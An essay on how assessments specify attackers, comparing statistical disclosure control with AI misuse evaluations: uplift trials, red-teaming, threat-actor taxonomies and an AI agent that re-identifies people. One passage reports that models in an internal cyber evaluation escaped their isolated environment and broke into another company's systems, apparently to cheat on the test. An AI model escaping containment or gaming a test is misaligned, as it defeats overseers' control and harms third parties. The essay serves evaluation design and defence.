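# Specifying Realistic Attackers for AI Capability Evaluations: Lessons from Disclosure Control

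## Attackers in disclosure control and in AI evaluation

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods statistical offices use to publish data about a population while limiting what the data reveal about any one person or business. Dangerous capability evaluation, a much younger practice, tests whether AI models can do something seriously harmful or help someone else do it. Both have to assume an attacker. The risk from a census file depends on who might search it, for what purpose and with what other information, and the risk from a model likewise depends on who uses it. An attacker specification is a written statement of the aim, skill, knowledge, resources, access and time that an assessment assumes the attacker has. Statisticians call this attacker an intruder, and AI evaluators usually use the term threat actor.

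### What statistical offices release, and what counts as disclosure

Statistical offices release tables and microdata. A frequency table counts people, such as the unemployed in each region, while a magnitude table adds up a quantity, such as the turnover of firms in an industry. Microdata contain one record per person or household, without names. Tables are the traditional product, but users also want microdata. Skinner's *Statistical Disclosure Control for Survey Data* explains that this is because nobody can list in advance all the analyses researchers will need. More detail makes a file more useful but also makes the people in it easier to recognise, and an office can remove that risk entirely only by publishing nothing.

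The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a reference work for European statistical offices, defines a disclosure as learning from released data something one did not already know about another person or organisation. In identity disclosure, or re-identification, the intruder links a record to the person it describes. In attribute disclosure, the intruder learns some characteristic of a known person. Skinner illustrates both with a table of deaths. If everyone in a district knows that a certain man has died, a count of one in the cell that fits him may well be him. If the table also divides deaths by cause, the reader learns what he died of.

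Attribute disclosure can happen without re-identification. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer (2018), in *The future of statistical disclosure control*, describe a file in which several people share the same age, profession and postcode and earn nearly the same salary. The intruder cannot tell which record belongs to the target but still learns the target's approximate salary. Tables that are harmless separately can also disclose information when combined. *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (Government Analysis Function, 2026), the guidance for British government statisticians, gives the example of one table that groups children as 0 to 4 and another that groups them as 0 to 5. Subtracting the first group's figures from the second's gives the figures for five-year-olds.

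Statistical offices remove names, addresses and identity numbers from microdata before release. The remaining details include age, occupation, place of residence, country of birth and family structure, and an uncommon combination of these can identify a person almost as surely as a name. *Building disclosure scenarios*, a guide from the UK Anonymisation Network (UKAN), gives the example of a married couple next door, both 16. The wife dies in childbirth, leaving her husband a widower with a baby. If a neighbour who works with survey data opens a file without names and finds a 16-year-old widower with a young child in the same area, the neighbour will probably conclude that this is the boy next door.

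Someone who thinks they recognise a 16-year-old widower in a file may be wrong. The 2011 census recorded seven in the UK, so a person who goes by age and marital status alone has about a one in seven chance of picking the right one. If the record also shows that he has a child and gives almost any indication of place, it quite likely describes a single person. None of these facts is secret, so the harm comes from whatever else the record contains or, if the file covers people with a sexually transmitted disease, for example, from the mere fact that he is in it.

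Age, marital status, the child and the area are the key variables in this story because the neighbour knows them and the file contains them. Auxiliary information is whatever an intruder has or can get from outside the release. A credit agency holds different facts about the widower than his neighbour does, so it would match on different columns. UKAN therefore ties key variables to a particular scenario and separates them from the longer list of columns that might identify someone in at least one scenario. An office has to decide which intruder it is considering before it can sensibly choose which columns to blur.

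The neighbour in the story recognised someone by accident. UKAN regards this kind of recognition as a fairly small risk in a large file, since a person's record has to appear on screen in front of someone who happens to know them. Statisticians focus mostly on intruders who search on purpose.

### Three ways to test a model for misuse

A model can be dangerous while doing exactly what its user asks. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, therefore distinguishes whether a model behaves as intended from what it enables a particular actor to accomplish. Evaluators use three main designs to study the latter, which differ in what they compare.

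Automated tests give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks, score its answers, and compare the score with that of other models, earlier models, or an expert. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) gives an early example, in which accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but they include no attacker, because nobody in them is trying to achieve anything with the answers.

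In expert red-teaming, domain experts try to get harmful help from a model, often by getting around its safeguards. They compare what they can extract with what the developer meant to allow. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that these exercises stop as soon as the harmful text appears. The exercises therefore don't test whether a user could act on the text, or how far the same user would have got with a search engine.

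Expert judgement alone leaves the same gap. In its first cyber study, the UK AI Safety Institute worked with Trail of Bits, a security firm, whose experts divided an attack into separate tasks and compared the model's performance on each with that of experts. The institute concluded that a model might help novices with a limited number of tasks, but acknowledged that the study had no baseline of people working without a model.

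A human uplift trial supplies that baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from an association of AI developers, sketches a biological version in which one group gets a model, a control group gets web search only, and both attempt steps of a laboratory protocol. The difference between the groups is the uplift, meaning the gain in what an attacker can achieve with the model over what they could achieve without it. Vaccaro and colleagues want a third condition in which the model works alone, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer. They express uplift as a ratio:

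U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

A value of 1 means no gain, and a value of 5 means the success rate is five times as high. If the unaided group never succeeds, U is infinite, which they interpret as a warning that people who could not do the task before can do it now. The ratio is easy to understand but doesn't show the success rates themselves, so a rise from 1% to 5% gives the same U = 5 as a rise from 20% to 100%.

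The organisers of a trial specify an attacker even if they don't intend to. The participants they choose determine the attacker's skill (the UK's AI Security Institute mentions novices and computer science undergraduates), and the tools they allow the control group determine what the attacker would have used without the model. Elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training, represents the attacker's own effort. Even for tests of a model's upper limit, the Frontier Model Forum advises against assuming an adversary with unlimited resources. It suggests a more specific attacker, such as a thief who has the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) but little computing power or data to train it further.

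Organisations also define uplift differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK institute applies the term to harmful tasks carried out by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one version of a model to the next. Two published uplift figures may therefore measure very different things.

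### The attempt and its success

Marsh and colleagues, arguing in 1991 for the release of anonymised samples from that year's British census, divided the risk in two. Elliot and Dale quote the formula in Statistics Netherlands' *Statistical disclosure control* (1999):

pr(identification) = pr(identification | attempt) × pr(attempt)

The first factor on the right is the probability that an intruder who tries to identify someone succeeds, and the second is the probability that anyone tries. Marsh and colleagues calculated the first factor and found it negligible. They assumed the second was also small, reasoning that poor odds would discourage people from trying.

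Elliot and Dale objected that the chance of success depends on the method of attack, which depends on what the intruder wants. Marsh and colleagues were thinking of the owner of a large database who wants to add census information to it. A journalist who wants to discredit the census needs only one match, with anyone, and may get the story without verifying the match. The first factor therefore has no single value, and the formula has to be applied to one kind of attacker at a time.

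Most work in disclosure control nevertheless estimates only the first factor. Hundepool and colleagues build their standard risk measure on an intruder who always tries to match, which amounts to setting pr(attempt) to 1. The Government Analysis Function tells statisticians that their assessment does not concern whether an intruder is likely to exist or to be motivated. The reason, according to the Statistics Netherlands volume, is that it is generally impossible to put a number on the chance of an attempt. Statistical offices try to lower that chance without measuring it, by issuing licences that forbid attempts at identification and by keeping the most detailed files on their own premises.

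AI evaluation has the same limitation. The formula still holds with "harm" in place of "identification", but an uplift trial instructs its participants to attempt the task, so it can only estimate the probability of success given an attempt. CSIS lists six things that an evaluation should measure, including the harmful outcome, the actor's existing resources, the bottleneck that the model removes and the constraints that remain, but not how likely the actor is to try.

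Leaving out the second factor is defensible as caution, but it can also make a release look safer than it is. If Marsh and colleagues were right that poor odds deter intruders, a model that improves the odds should lead to more attempts, and a test that takes the attempt as given will miss that increase.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

| | Disclosure control | AI misuse evaluation |
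|---|---|---|
| What goes out | Released file | Released model |
| Assumed attacker | Intruder | Threat actor |
| What the attacker brings | Key variables | Prior knowledge |
| What counts as success | Re-identification or attribute disclosure | A harmful task done, or done better |
| Test with people | Intruder test | Uplift trial |

The parallel in the third row, between an intruder's key variables and a model user's prior knowledge, is inexact. Key variables help an intruder where they overlap with the file, so an intruder who knows more is nearly always more dangerous. Prior knowledge helps a model's user ask the right question and notice a wrong answer, but it also raises what that user could have done without the model. An expert may therefore be a more dangerous attacker than a novice and still show a smaller uplift.

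In an intruder test, volunteers get the protected data, internet access and a fixed amount of time to try to identify people. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer divide the work into gathering information, making it comparable with the protected data, carrying out the attack, and verifying the result. Verification has no full equivalent in AI evaluation. A statistical office can let volunteers commit the actual breach, under a signed promise of confidentiality, and check each claimed match against the truth. AI evaluators cannot carry out a biological attack to see whether it works, so uplift trials use harmless substitute tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that success on these does not always predict success on the real task. Uplift trials do, however, have a control group, which the usual intruder test lacks.

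The biggest difference is in what happens after the attacker succeeds. When census protection fails, the breach is complete once the record is exposed. Someone who has obtained dangerous advice from a model still has to carry it out, and in biology or nuclear weapons that takes materials, equipment and facilities, which, as CSIS stresses, a model cannot supply. Cyberattacks face far fewer obstacles because the whole operation takes place on computers, and the model may even carry out most of it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, apparently to cheat on the test. Disclosure control has no concept for a release that acts by itself, because a census file never does.

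The harms also differ in scale. A re-identified record hurts one person or household, and perhaps public trust in the census, while the worst outcomes that AI evaluators consider could kill a great many people. The residual risk that a statistical office reasonably accepts is therefore no guide to what a model's developer should accept.

Whether a release can be undone depends more on its form than on whether it is a dataset or an AI model. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, or tighten its safeguards, but cannot take back answers the model has already given. Published microdata and published weights cannot be recalled. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* points out that once weights are public, others can retrain the model to get past its safeguards. Open weights thus resemble a public-use data file, which the Government Analysis Function expects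 to need so much protection that little research value remains. For either kind of release, the specification has to cover attackers who appear years later with better tools and more auxiliary information.

Suppose two people plan to break into the network of a mid-sized company and extort money from it, and an evaluator wants to know whether a new model would help them. The answer depends on their skill, what they already know about the company, what they can buy, how they access the model and how long they are willing to keep trying, none of which has been specified yet.

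## Listing the attackers and their aims

An attacker specification starts with a list of who might attack and what each of them wants. Early lists in disclosure control were short. In 1988 Paass analysed six scenarios in which the intruder knew between seven and 68 characteristics of each target, a range based on judgements about what such an intruder might already know. In their 1991 case for releasing British census samples, Marsh and colleagues named two sources of attack. One was the holder of a database, such as a credit reference agency, who wants to update it with census information. The other was a journalist or computer hacker who wants to identify someone solely to discredit the census.

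The credit agency wants the information itself, while the journalist wants the public reaction. Marsh and colleagues' calculation covered only the database holder. Elliot and Dale, in the Statistics Netherlands volume, pointed out that it supports a general conclusion only if matching against a large database is the best method of attack and the owners of large databases are the main threat. They disputed both assumptions and added political parties, government departments, law enforcement agencies and identity thieves to the list of attackers.

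Other researchers had no list and based the intruder on the available data. Müller and colleagues ran their matching experiments against a directory of scientists, so their intruder knew exactly what the directory contained. Greenberg and Voshell picked 15 characteristics and gave no reason beyond calling them possible key variables. An AI evaluator who starts from an existing benchmark does much the same thing, because the benchmark's questions then determine what the attacker wants to know.

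### Elliot and Dale's scheme

Elliot and Dale proposed that a statistical office describe each imagined attack under 11 headings. The right-hand column below, which is not part of their scheme, lists a possible equivalent of each heading for an AI evaluation.

| Component | What the office records | Counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why the intruder attacks, and what would satisfy them | The same |
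| Means | Skills, knowledge and computing power | The same, plus money and equipment |
| Opportunity | How the intruder gets the file | How the attacker gets access to the model |
| Attack type | The general method | The way the attacker uses the model |
| Key variables | What the intruder can match on | What the attacker already knows |
| Target variables | What the intruder wants to learn | What the attacker needs from the model |
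| Effect of data divergence | How errors and old data hinder matching | How the model's mistakes hinder the attacker |
| Likelihood of success | The chance of reaching the goal | The same |
| Goals achievable by other means | Easier, legal or surer routes to the goal | Routes that do not need this model |
| Consequences of attempt | Effects on confidentiality and public confidence | Harm done, including by failed attempts |
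| Likelihood of attempt | A judgement based on the other entries | The same |

Motivation comes first because most of the other entries depend on it. Elliot and Dale divide it into a rationale, such as discrediting the census, and goals, which are the outcomes the intruder wants, such as a publicly known match. Disclosure is only a means to a goal, so "likelihood of success" means the chance of reaching the goal, which can be much higher than the chance of identifying anyone correctly.

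The goal also determines the best method of attack almost by itself. Elliot and Dale describe five types:

- A database cross-match compares a whole outside database with the released file, usually to add information to the database.
- A search for one specific person adds to or checks what the intruder knows about them. The hypothetical example is a tax authority looking for the income of someone it suspects of evasion.
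- A search for an arbitrary person suits an intruder who wants to claim that identification is possible and does not care whom they identify.
- An attack on a specific group has the same purpose, but starts with people who are distinctive or well documented, such as the members of a profession with a public register.
- Reversed matching starts with an unusual record in the file and looks for that person in the outside world. It is a variation on the other four.

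Elliot and Dale consider, under opportunity, how an intruder might get a file restricted to licensed users. The intruder might work through an authorised user, either willing or threatened, or might break into or steal a computer that holds a copy. So many people hold a typical public-use file that, for many kinds of attack, Elliot and Dale think it prudent to assume that anyone who has decided to use it can get it. The same assumption suits an AI model with public weights.

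AI evaluators would most easily overlook the heading "goals achievable by other means". Elliot and Dale call it crucial to whether anyone attempts an attack. An intruder who has an easier, legal or more reliable route will probably take it. An uplift trial that gives the control group a search engine makes a similar but narrower comparison, because both groups have to attempt the same task, whereas a real attacker can switch to a different one. Someone who wants money and cannot break into a company might try to deceive its accounts department, and an evaluator who scores only break-ins would learn nothing about that choice.

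Much of disclosure control works by leaving the intruder unsure whether a match is right, but that uncertainty doesn't deter an attacker who needs only a credible claim. A journalist can arrange for a volunteer to be found in the data and then report that identification is possible, without any breach of confidentiality. A newspaper can run a personal story about a match that nobody has verified, and Elliot and Dale expect such a story to make the apparent breach seem larger to readers. Even news of a failed attempt can do harm, because it shows that somebody thought the attempt worth making.

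The AI equivalent is someone who wants to show that a model is dangerous and needs only a screenshot of alarming text. It hardly matters to this attacker whether the instructions in the text would work. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise red-teaming exercises that end once harmful text appears. Ending there is appropriate when testing for this attacker, but much too early when testing for one who means to follow the instructions.

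UKAN later reordered the scheme. In the new order, an office first settles motivation, means, opportunity and the alternatives, then uses them to derive the attack type and key variables, and finally judges likelihood and consequences. UKAN also added a question about whether changing the data, or the conditions of their use, would alter the result.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 shows how an organisation can use such a list. The organisers invited researchers to predict how children in a long-running study of American families, many of them disadvantaged, were doing at 15. The outcomes included school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The background file described 4,242 families with 12,942 variables. *Privacy, ethics, and data access* (Lundberg, Narayanan and colleagues, 2018) explains how the organisers decided which attackers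 to worry about.

The organisers first imagined an attacker nobody could stop. A billionaire like Lex Luthor, Superman's enemy, could pay for a private census of every child born in the study's cities from 1998 to 2000, match it to the file and identify everyone. No useful release could be protected against such an attacker, so the organisers asked more narrowly who might have the skills and outside information for an attack, and who might have a reason to carry one out.

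The organisers settled on five attackers, roughly in order of risk. A privacy researcher has the skill to carry out an attack and wants a publishable demonstration. A nosy neighbour wants to know about one person. The organisers had in mind a mother looking up the father's answers, which is easier because she can find her own record first. A troll wants attention or trouble and might post families' details online. A journalist wants to make a larger point, which the organisers thought threatened their own reputations more than the families. A cheater wants to win the challenge and could do so by identifying the families and asking them what had happened.

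Academic journals favor new methods, so privacy researchers are likely to overlook a dataset that is too easy to re-identify, according to Lundberg and colleagues. This complicates Marsh and colleagues' assumption that poor odds deter attempts. Better odds can make an attempt more or less likely depending on the attacker's aim, so an evaluator needs to know that aim to predict the effect.

The organisers also considered governments, companies and criminals, but set them aside. They accepted that parts of the US government probably had the skill and data to re-identify people, but judged that the file held little of value to it. A blackmailer looking for compromising facts about the rich would find better material elsewhere. This reasoning applies Elliot and Dale's "other means" test. However, it relies on a judgement about incentives at one time, and a government's interest in poor families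 could change after the file is released.

The organisers then attacked their own data. They looked for outside sources that contained both names and variables from the study, and used one of them. Many respondents were unique in both the study and the outside source, even though the attack used no geographic information. A few variables accounted for most of this uniqueness, especially continuous ones such as age, and the organisers removed or altered those they thought an attacker was most likely to use. They also learned that an attacker would probably need a national source, which is hard to assemble because the states' records differ.

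Several of their other defences followed from the attackers' aims. To discourage cheaters, the organisers offered a trip to Princeton instead of a large cash prize. They avoided calling the data "anonymized" because privacy researchers like to correct such claims, and they sought little publicity so that the project would be a less attractive target for trolls and journalists. They also asked applicants why they wanted to take part. They followed up on about ten of the 472 applications, and one applicant with experience of re-identification attacks never replied and did not get the data. A list of only the attackers' skills and resources would have suggested few of these defences.

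### Attackers in AI developers' safety policies

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly advises AI developers to write down the skills, tools and resources an attack requires, how capable different attackers are, and which attacker intentions they are considering. But it works in a different order from Elliot and Dale. It says threat modelling typically begins with the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure, and then identifies who might cause them.

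Starting from the outcome makes sense when the main worry is a catastrophe, but it tends to leave out attackers with ordinary aims, who do moderate damage to many victims. The Frontier Model Forum considers it an open question how to define uplift that accumulates across a population of novices, as opposed to uplift that lets a single actor carry out one very large attack.

Companies' descriptions of attackers vary widely. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every description of an attacker from the safety policies of twelve developers as of 21 April 2026. In these policies, a company states what it will do if a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. Zhang looked at cyberattacks and at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

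Magic, a developer of coding models, gives the most precise description. Its attacker has the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, spends three months and $1 million on computing, and tries to break critical infrastructure. Amazon refers to a moderately skilled actor, meaning someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. Google DeepMind refers to "well-resourced state actors" and OpenAI to "professional hackers", but neither specifies how much money or what level of skill it means. Anthropic describes several attackers for the weapons category but none for cyber. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe none for either category.

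Zhang argues that this undermines the policies' promises of realistic testing, because a test can be realistic only for a particular attacker. He also notes that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no descriptions, even though they cannot withdraw a model after releasing it.

Nearly all the phrases in Zhang's collection describe skill or resources. The clearest exception is "terrorists", in OpenAI's policy, but even that word doesn't specify an aim. A terrorist may want mass casualties, publicity or a concession from a government, and a frightening but false claim could be enough to get publicity and perhaps a concession.

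### Whether the aim belongs in the specification

Zhang proposes that every developer describe its attackers by the same six attributes:

- technical sophistication, meaning the ability to use, host or modify an AI model
- prior domain knowledge, such as training in microbiology or hacking
- organisational capacity, from a lone actor to a large institution
- operational infrastructure, meaning the equipment and facilities the attacker already has
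- financial capacity, meaning what the attacker can buy
- time horizon, including preparation

Each attribute has four or five tiers, and a profile gives a tier, or a range of tiers, for all six. The profile shows combinations that a phrase like "moderately capable" would hide. One of Zhang's two examples is a radicalised graduate researcher who knows a lot of microbiology but has little money or AI experience. The other is a criminal group of five with the opposite strengths. He suggests testing whether AI can help the researcher, who already has the knowledge, to plan, and whether it can help the criminals fill gaps in their knowledge.

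Zhang's six attributes don't include the attacker's aim. Zhang built the taxonomy around "capacities" that help someone cause harm with AI, and an aim isn't a capacity. Aims still appear in the examples and can determine an attribute. The criminal group is "motivated by financial gain", and Zhang gives it a time horizon of between a day and a week because its members want quick payoffs.

There are reasons to leave motive out. Zhang's tiers rank attackers by capability, which makes two evaluations comparable, but greed, revenge and ideology have no such order. Evaluators also seldom know what people want, and a dangerous capability may do damage whatever its user intended. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious use of its Claude models, accounts for this last point in its risk score. It adds the components of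 the score, where traditional formulas multiply them, so an account with no evident bad intent can still score highly. Its example is an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding tool and accidentally produces an attack program that could spread by itself.

That approach works for deciding which accounts deserve investigation after the fact. But an evaluator has to tell test participants what to attempt and scorers what counts as success. Suppose two groups have identical entries for all six attributes, but one wants a company to pay a ransom and the other wants to put it out of business. The first group needs the company to remain able to pay, so a test that counts only destroyed systems would record a failure for a model that had given that group everything it needed.

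The specification should therefore include the attacker's aim alongside the six attributes, probably as a written field without tiers. The ranking problem affects only comparisons between attackers with different aims, which are doubtful anyway.

### Attackers actually observed

A list of imagined attackers needs checking against real ones. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough recorded detail to classify. They sorted 13,873 observed actions using ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

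Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks. About 69% used the model to develop tools, mainly malicious software, and only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Users in the latter group had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

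After the researchers removed technical sophistication from the score, sophistication correlated with what remained at only r = 0.28, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. Skill may matter more than this suggests, because the data include only people whom Anthropic caught, and the most skilled misusers may be the best at avoiding detection. The score also measures how worrying an account is and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed. Still, the result gives developers a reason not to define attackers by skill alone.

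The study provides much less information about attackers' aims. It describes one espionage campaign, which targeted governments and critical infrastructure and received the maximum score of 100, but it doesn't break down the 832 accounts by what their users wanted, so a developer could not use it to find out whether extortionists outnumber spies. Anthropic's investigators presumably have some idea, at least for users who stated their purpose, and publishing even rough proportions would help other evaluators decide which attackers to list.

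The theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in October 2026 is a single case, but the aim is clearer. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) summarises the company's first report. The operation began in June. The attackers got into two engineers' computers using a fake job interview and an advertisement that concealed software, then took $6.3 billion through a third engineer's computer. Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) reports that they also used one of Binance's internal AI tools.

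The FBI blamed a North Korean campaign known as TraderTraitor. According to Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, US authorities have previously linked it to thefts meant to raise revenue for the regime. The attacker was thus a state stealing money, and a list that assigned espionage and sabotage to states and theft to criminals would have left it out. The case also weakens the inference in Zhang's example, since these attackers wanted money and worked for months to get it. Evaluators should therefore specify the time horizon separately from the aim.

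The thieves' goal, in Elliot and Dale's sense, was money the regime could spend, and the theft alone did not achieve it. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) describes how the thieves spent the following days moving the funds through thousands of transactions to obscure their origin and turn them into something they could cash out. The FBI could therefore still hope to stop them from reaching their goal by asking exchanges to block the transfers.

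Most AI threat models leave out attackers who reach a model through an organisation that uses it legitimately. Developers usually imagine an attacker who opens an account or downloads the weights, and an uplift trial likewise gives the model to the attackers. At Binance, the attackers hijacked an AI tool that the company was legitimately using. A security expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* says the company's own AI tools became part of the attack. Elliot and Dale's heading of opportunity would have prompted someone to ask about this route in 1999, because it covers authorised users and computers that hold a copy of the data. A list of attackers for an AI model should include people who are not customers themselves but could reach the model through one.

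### The aims of the extortion group

The evaluator can now fill in the fields about the aim of the two people who plan to extort money from a mid-sized company.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Money |
| Goal | A company pays, and the two can spend the payment without being traced |
| Choice of victim | Any mid-sized company that seems able to pay |
| Least that would suffice | The company believes the group holds data worth paying to keep private |
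| Other means | An easier victim; a fraud or a bluff that needs no break-in |
| Outcomes they want to avoid | Arrest; a victim too badly damaged to pay |

The third entry means that any victim will do for this attacker, just as a match with anyone will do for Elliot and Dale's journalist. If participants failed to break into a single simulated network, that would be weak evidence about whether a group that can move on to a weaker company would fail. The evaluator should offer several networks with different defences and count success on any of them.

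The group in the fourth entry needs only enough genuine material to persuade the company's managers, not control of the whole network. It might even persuade them by bluffing, with no material, and a model could make the bluff more convincing without helping anyone break in. The evaluator therefore scores separately whether participants obtain data from a simulated network and whether people playing the managers believe the group's claim. The control group must also be free to bluff. Otherwise the evaluator would credit the model with payments the attackers could have obtained without it.

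## Setting the attacker's skill

The evaluator knows what the two extortionists want and now has to decide how capable they are. British organisations that release data have had official guidance on a similar question since 2012.

### The motivated intruder

UK data protection law covers information that identifies a living person, but it gave organisations no practical way to tell whether a release would do so. In its 2012 code of practice, *Anonymisation*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells them to imagine a "motivated intruder" and consider whether this person would succeed in identifying someone. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and all public documents, and investigates, for example by questioning people who may know more about the target or advertising for them to come forward. The code recommends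 equally ordinary checks, such as searching the web for a date of birth and postcode, or looking in newspaper archives for the name of a crime victim shown on a map.

This intruder is more capable than a "relatively inexpert" member of the public but less capable than someone with a lot of specialist expertise, analytical power or prior knowledge. An organisation can use its own staff as the intruder, and two organisations that do so are testing against roughly the same level of skill. The tribunal that hears data protection appeals also uses the standard.

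The 2012 intruder lacks four things, and each exclusion leaves out some real attackers:

- **Prior knowledge.** The intruder starts out knowing nothing about the target, which leaves out the 16-year-old widower's neighbour, as well as relatives and colleagues. The code discusses such people separately, and considers doctors and other professionals unlikely intruders if their profession requires confidentiality.
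- **Specialist knowledge, such as hacking.** This leaves out the privacy researcher, whom the organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge considered their most serious threat.
- **Specialist equipment.** This leaves out attackers who have far more computing power than an ordinary person.
- **Crime, such as burglary.** This leaves out a thief with a stolen customer list and an employee who copies one.

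A statistician who matches public files does not count as a motivated intruder, because the code places the intruder below anyone with great expertise or analytical power. The middle two exclusions might not rule the statistician out on their own. The code mentions skills, equipment and crime as ways "to gain access to data that is kept securely", so it is unclear whether these exclusions cover anything beyond break-ins.

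The difference matters in cases like the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers without their names. Researchers compared the ratings with reviews on a public film website and identified some of the subscribers. Any motivated intruder could have read the same website, but few would have known how to match the two.

The standard changed slowly. DWF's *Anonymisation pseudonymisation and privacy enhancing technologies* (2021), a law firm's summary of draft guidance, still describes a competent intruder with no prior knowledge. The final guidance appeared on 28 March 2025, according to the ICO's *About this guidance* (2025). Its chapter on identification, *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, keeps the competent intruder who investigates but drops all four exclusions. Organisations should now consider the intruder's relationship to the target,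 background knowledge and likely view of the data's value. If the data are valuable, as financial records are, the intruder "may well use specialist knowledge or equipment or resort to criminal acts". Organisations may even need to consider doctors and financial advisers if they could have a reason to break their professional rules.

The intruder's skill therefore now depends on their aim. This is more realistic but makes results harder to compare, because two organisations could test similar files against intruders with very different skills. Judging skill by the value of the data can also produce too weak an intruder when a release offers little gain but could do great harm. The ICO gives the example of a supermarket customer whose purchases point to a health condition. Nobody has an obvious reason to identify this customer, but exposure could be very distressing, so the ICO tells organisations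 to also consider the potential harm.

### The knowledgeable intruder

*Aspects of Statistical Disclosure Control* (Smith, 2011) had already assumed a more skilled attacker, a "knowledgeable data intruder" with the technical ability to get as much as possible out of the released data. This intruder knows the methods but may have no personal knowledge of the target.

Smith found that some ways of matching a sample to a population were better than others in every respect. A Bayesian strategy, which weighs the probabilities of the possible matches, gave a much higher chance of a correct match than traditional strategies would suggest. A file that is safe against one intruder can therefore be unsafe against another who has the same data but a better method. A statistical office that calculates risk using a mediocre method assumes, perhaps without realising it, that the intruder will use that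 method too.

An office that assumes a knowledgeable intruder doesn't have to guess how clever an attacker will be, because it can use the best method available to analyse the file. But an intruder might also look beyond the file. The ICO's intruder telephones the target's former colleagues, and no analysis of the released file shows what they would reveal, so an office needs to consider inquiries like these as well as calculations.

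### Skill supplied by an AI agent

Excluding specialist skill made sense while few people had it. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) tested whether an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as web search, could supply that skill. The attacker has the location history of one phone, which companies called data brokers sell without the owner's name, and tries to identify the owner. The attacker uses only free public sources and deceives nobody. The agent is more limited than the ICO's intruder, who may also ask people for information.

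The researchers recruited 43 people in Switzerland, who gave their home and work addresses. They simulated three weeks of phone locations around those addresses, adding errors and invented leisure trips to imitate a real broker's data. The agent inferred where each person lived and worked, searched public registers and websites for candidates, and looked for independent confirmation. It stopped without giving a name if the evidence was too weak.

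The researchers, who knew the answers, judged that public sources were enough to identify 25 of the 43 people unambiguously. The agent correctly named 18 of those 25 (72%), or 42% of the whole sample. It gave one wrong name. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average, and the agent completed all 43 in a day without human help.

Thees and colleagues compare the 72% with a 2007 study by Krumm, who used a simple program and an online directory to name about 5% of 172 drivers. Krumm's figure is a share of all the drivers, so 42% is the fairer comparison. That is still about eight times Krumm's figure, although some of the improvement comes from better maps and directories.

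The sample was small, the agent relied on Swiss registers that have no equivalent in some countries, and the researchers ran each case only once. They also had no human baseline. A patient amateur using the same websites might have found many of the same names, so the study shows what an attacker can do with a model but doesn't measure uplift. Building the agent took some expertise and rounds of refinement on six test cases. Thees and colleagues withheld their code and instructions, but they expect AI coding tools to make such agents easier to build.

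Even so, the study undermines a standard that gives the intruder the internet but no specialist skill. Once one skilled person has built such an agent, many unskilled people can run it for a few dollars per target. The 2025 guidance lists AI chatbots with libraries and church records as likely sources of information for the intruder. This understates what an agent does, since it can also piece together the facts for the intruder. An organisation should therefore consider what a reasonably competent person could achieve with the best agent they could get.

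### Novices and experts in AI evaluation

AI developers have no common standard like the motivated intruder, and the policy wording that Zhang collected shows that they define skill levels differently. For chemical and biological weapons, OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while G42, an Emirati company, describes someone with only introductory experience of biology. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background, but Microsoft gives an education in those subjects as an example of medium skill.

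The word "expert" is similarly unclear. Microsoft uses it to mean someone educated to PhD level in a related field, while OpenAI and Magic do not define it. Meta refers to low-, moderate- and high-skill attackers but does not say where one level ends and the next begins.

Two of Zhang's six attributes offer a common scale:

| Tier | Skill with AI | Knowledge of the field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts a model through an existing interface | Has no relevant knowledge |
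| 2 | Runs and controls their own copy of a model | Knows the concepts and can follow a protocol |
| 3 | Builds tools and workflows around models | Has some specific expertise and can plan an approach |
| 4 | Alters a model's weights, for instance by further training | Does the work and solves problems independently |
| 5 | Achieves what nobody thought possible | Has intuitive mastery and innovates |

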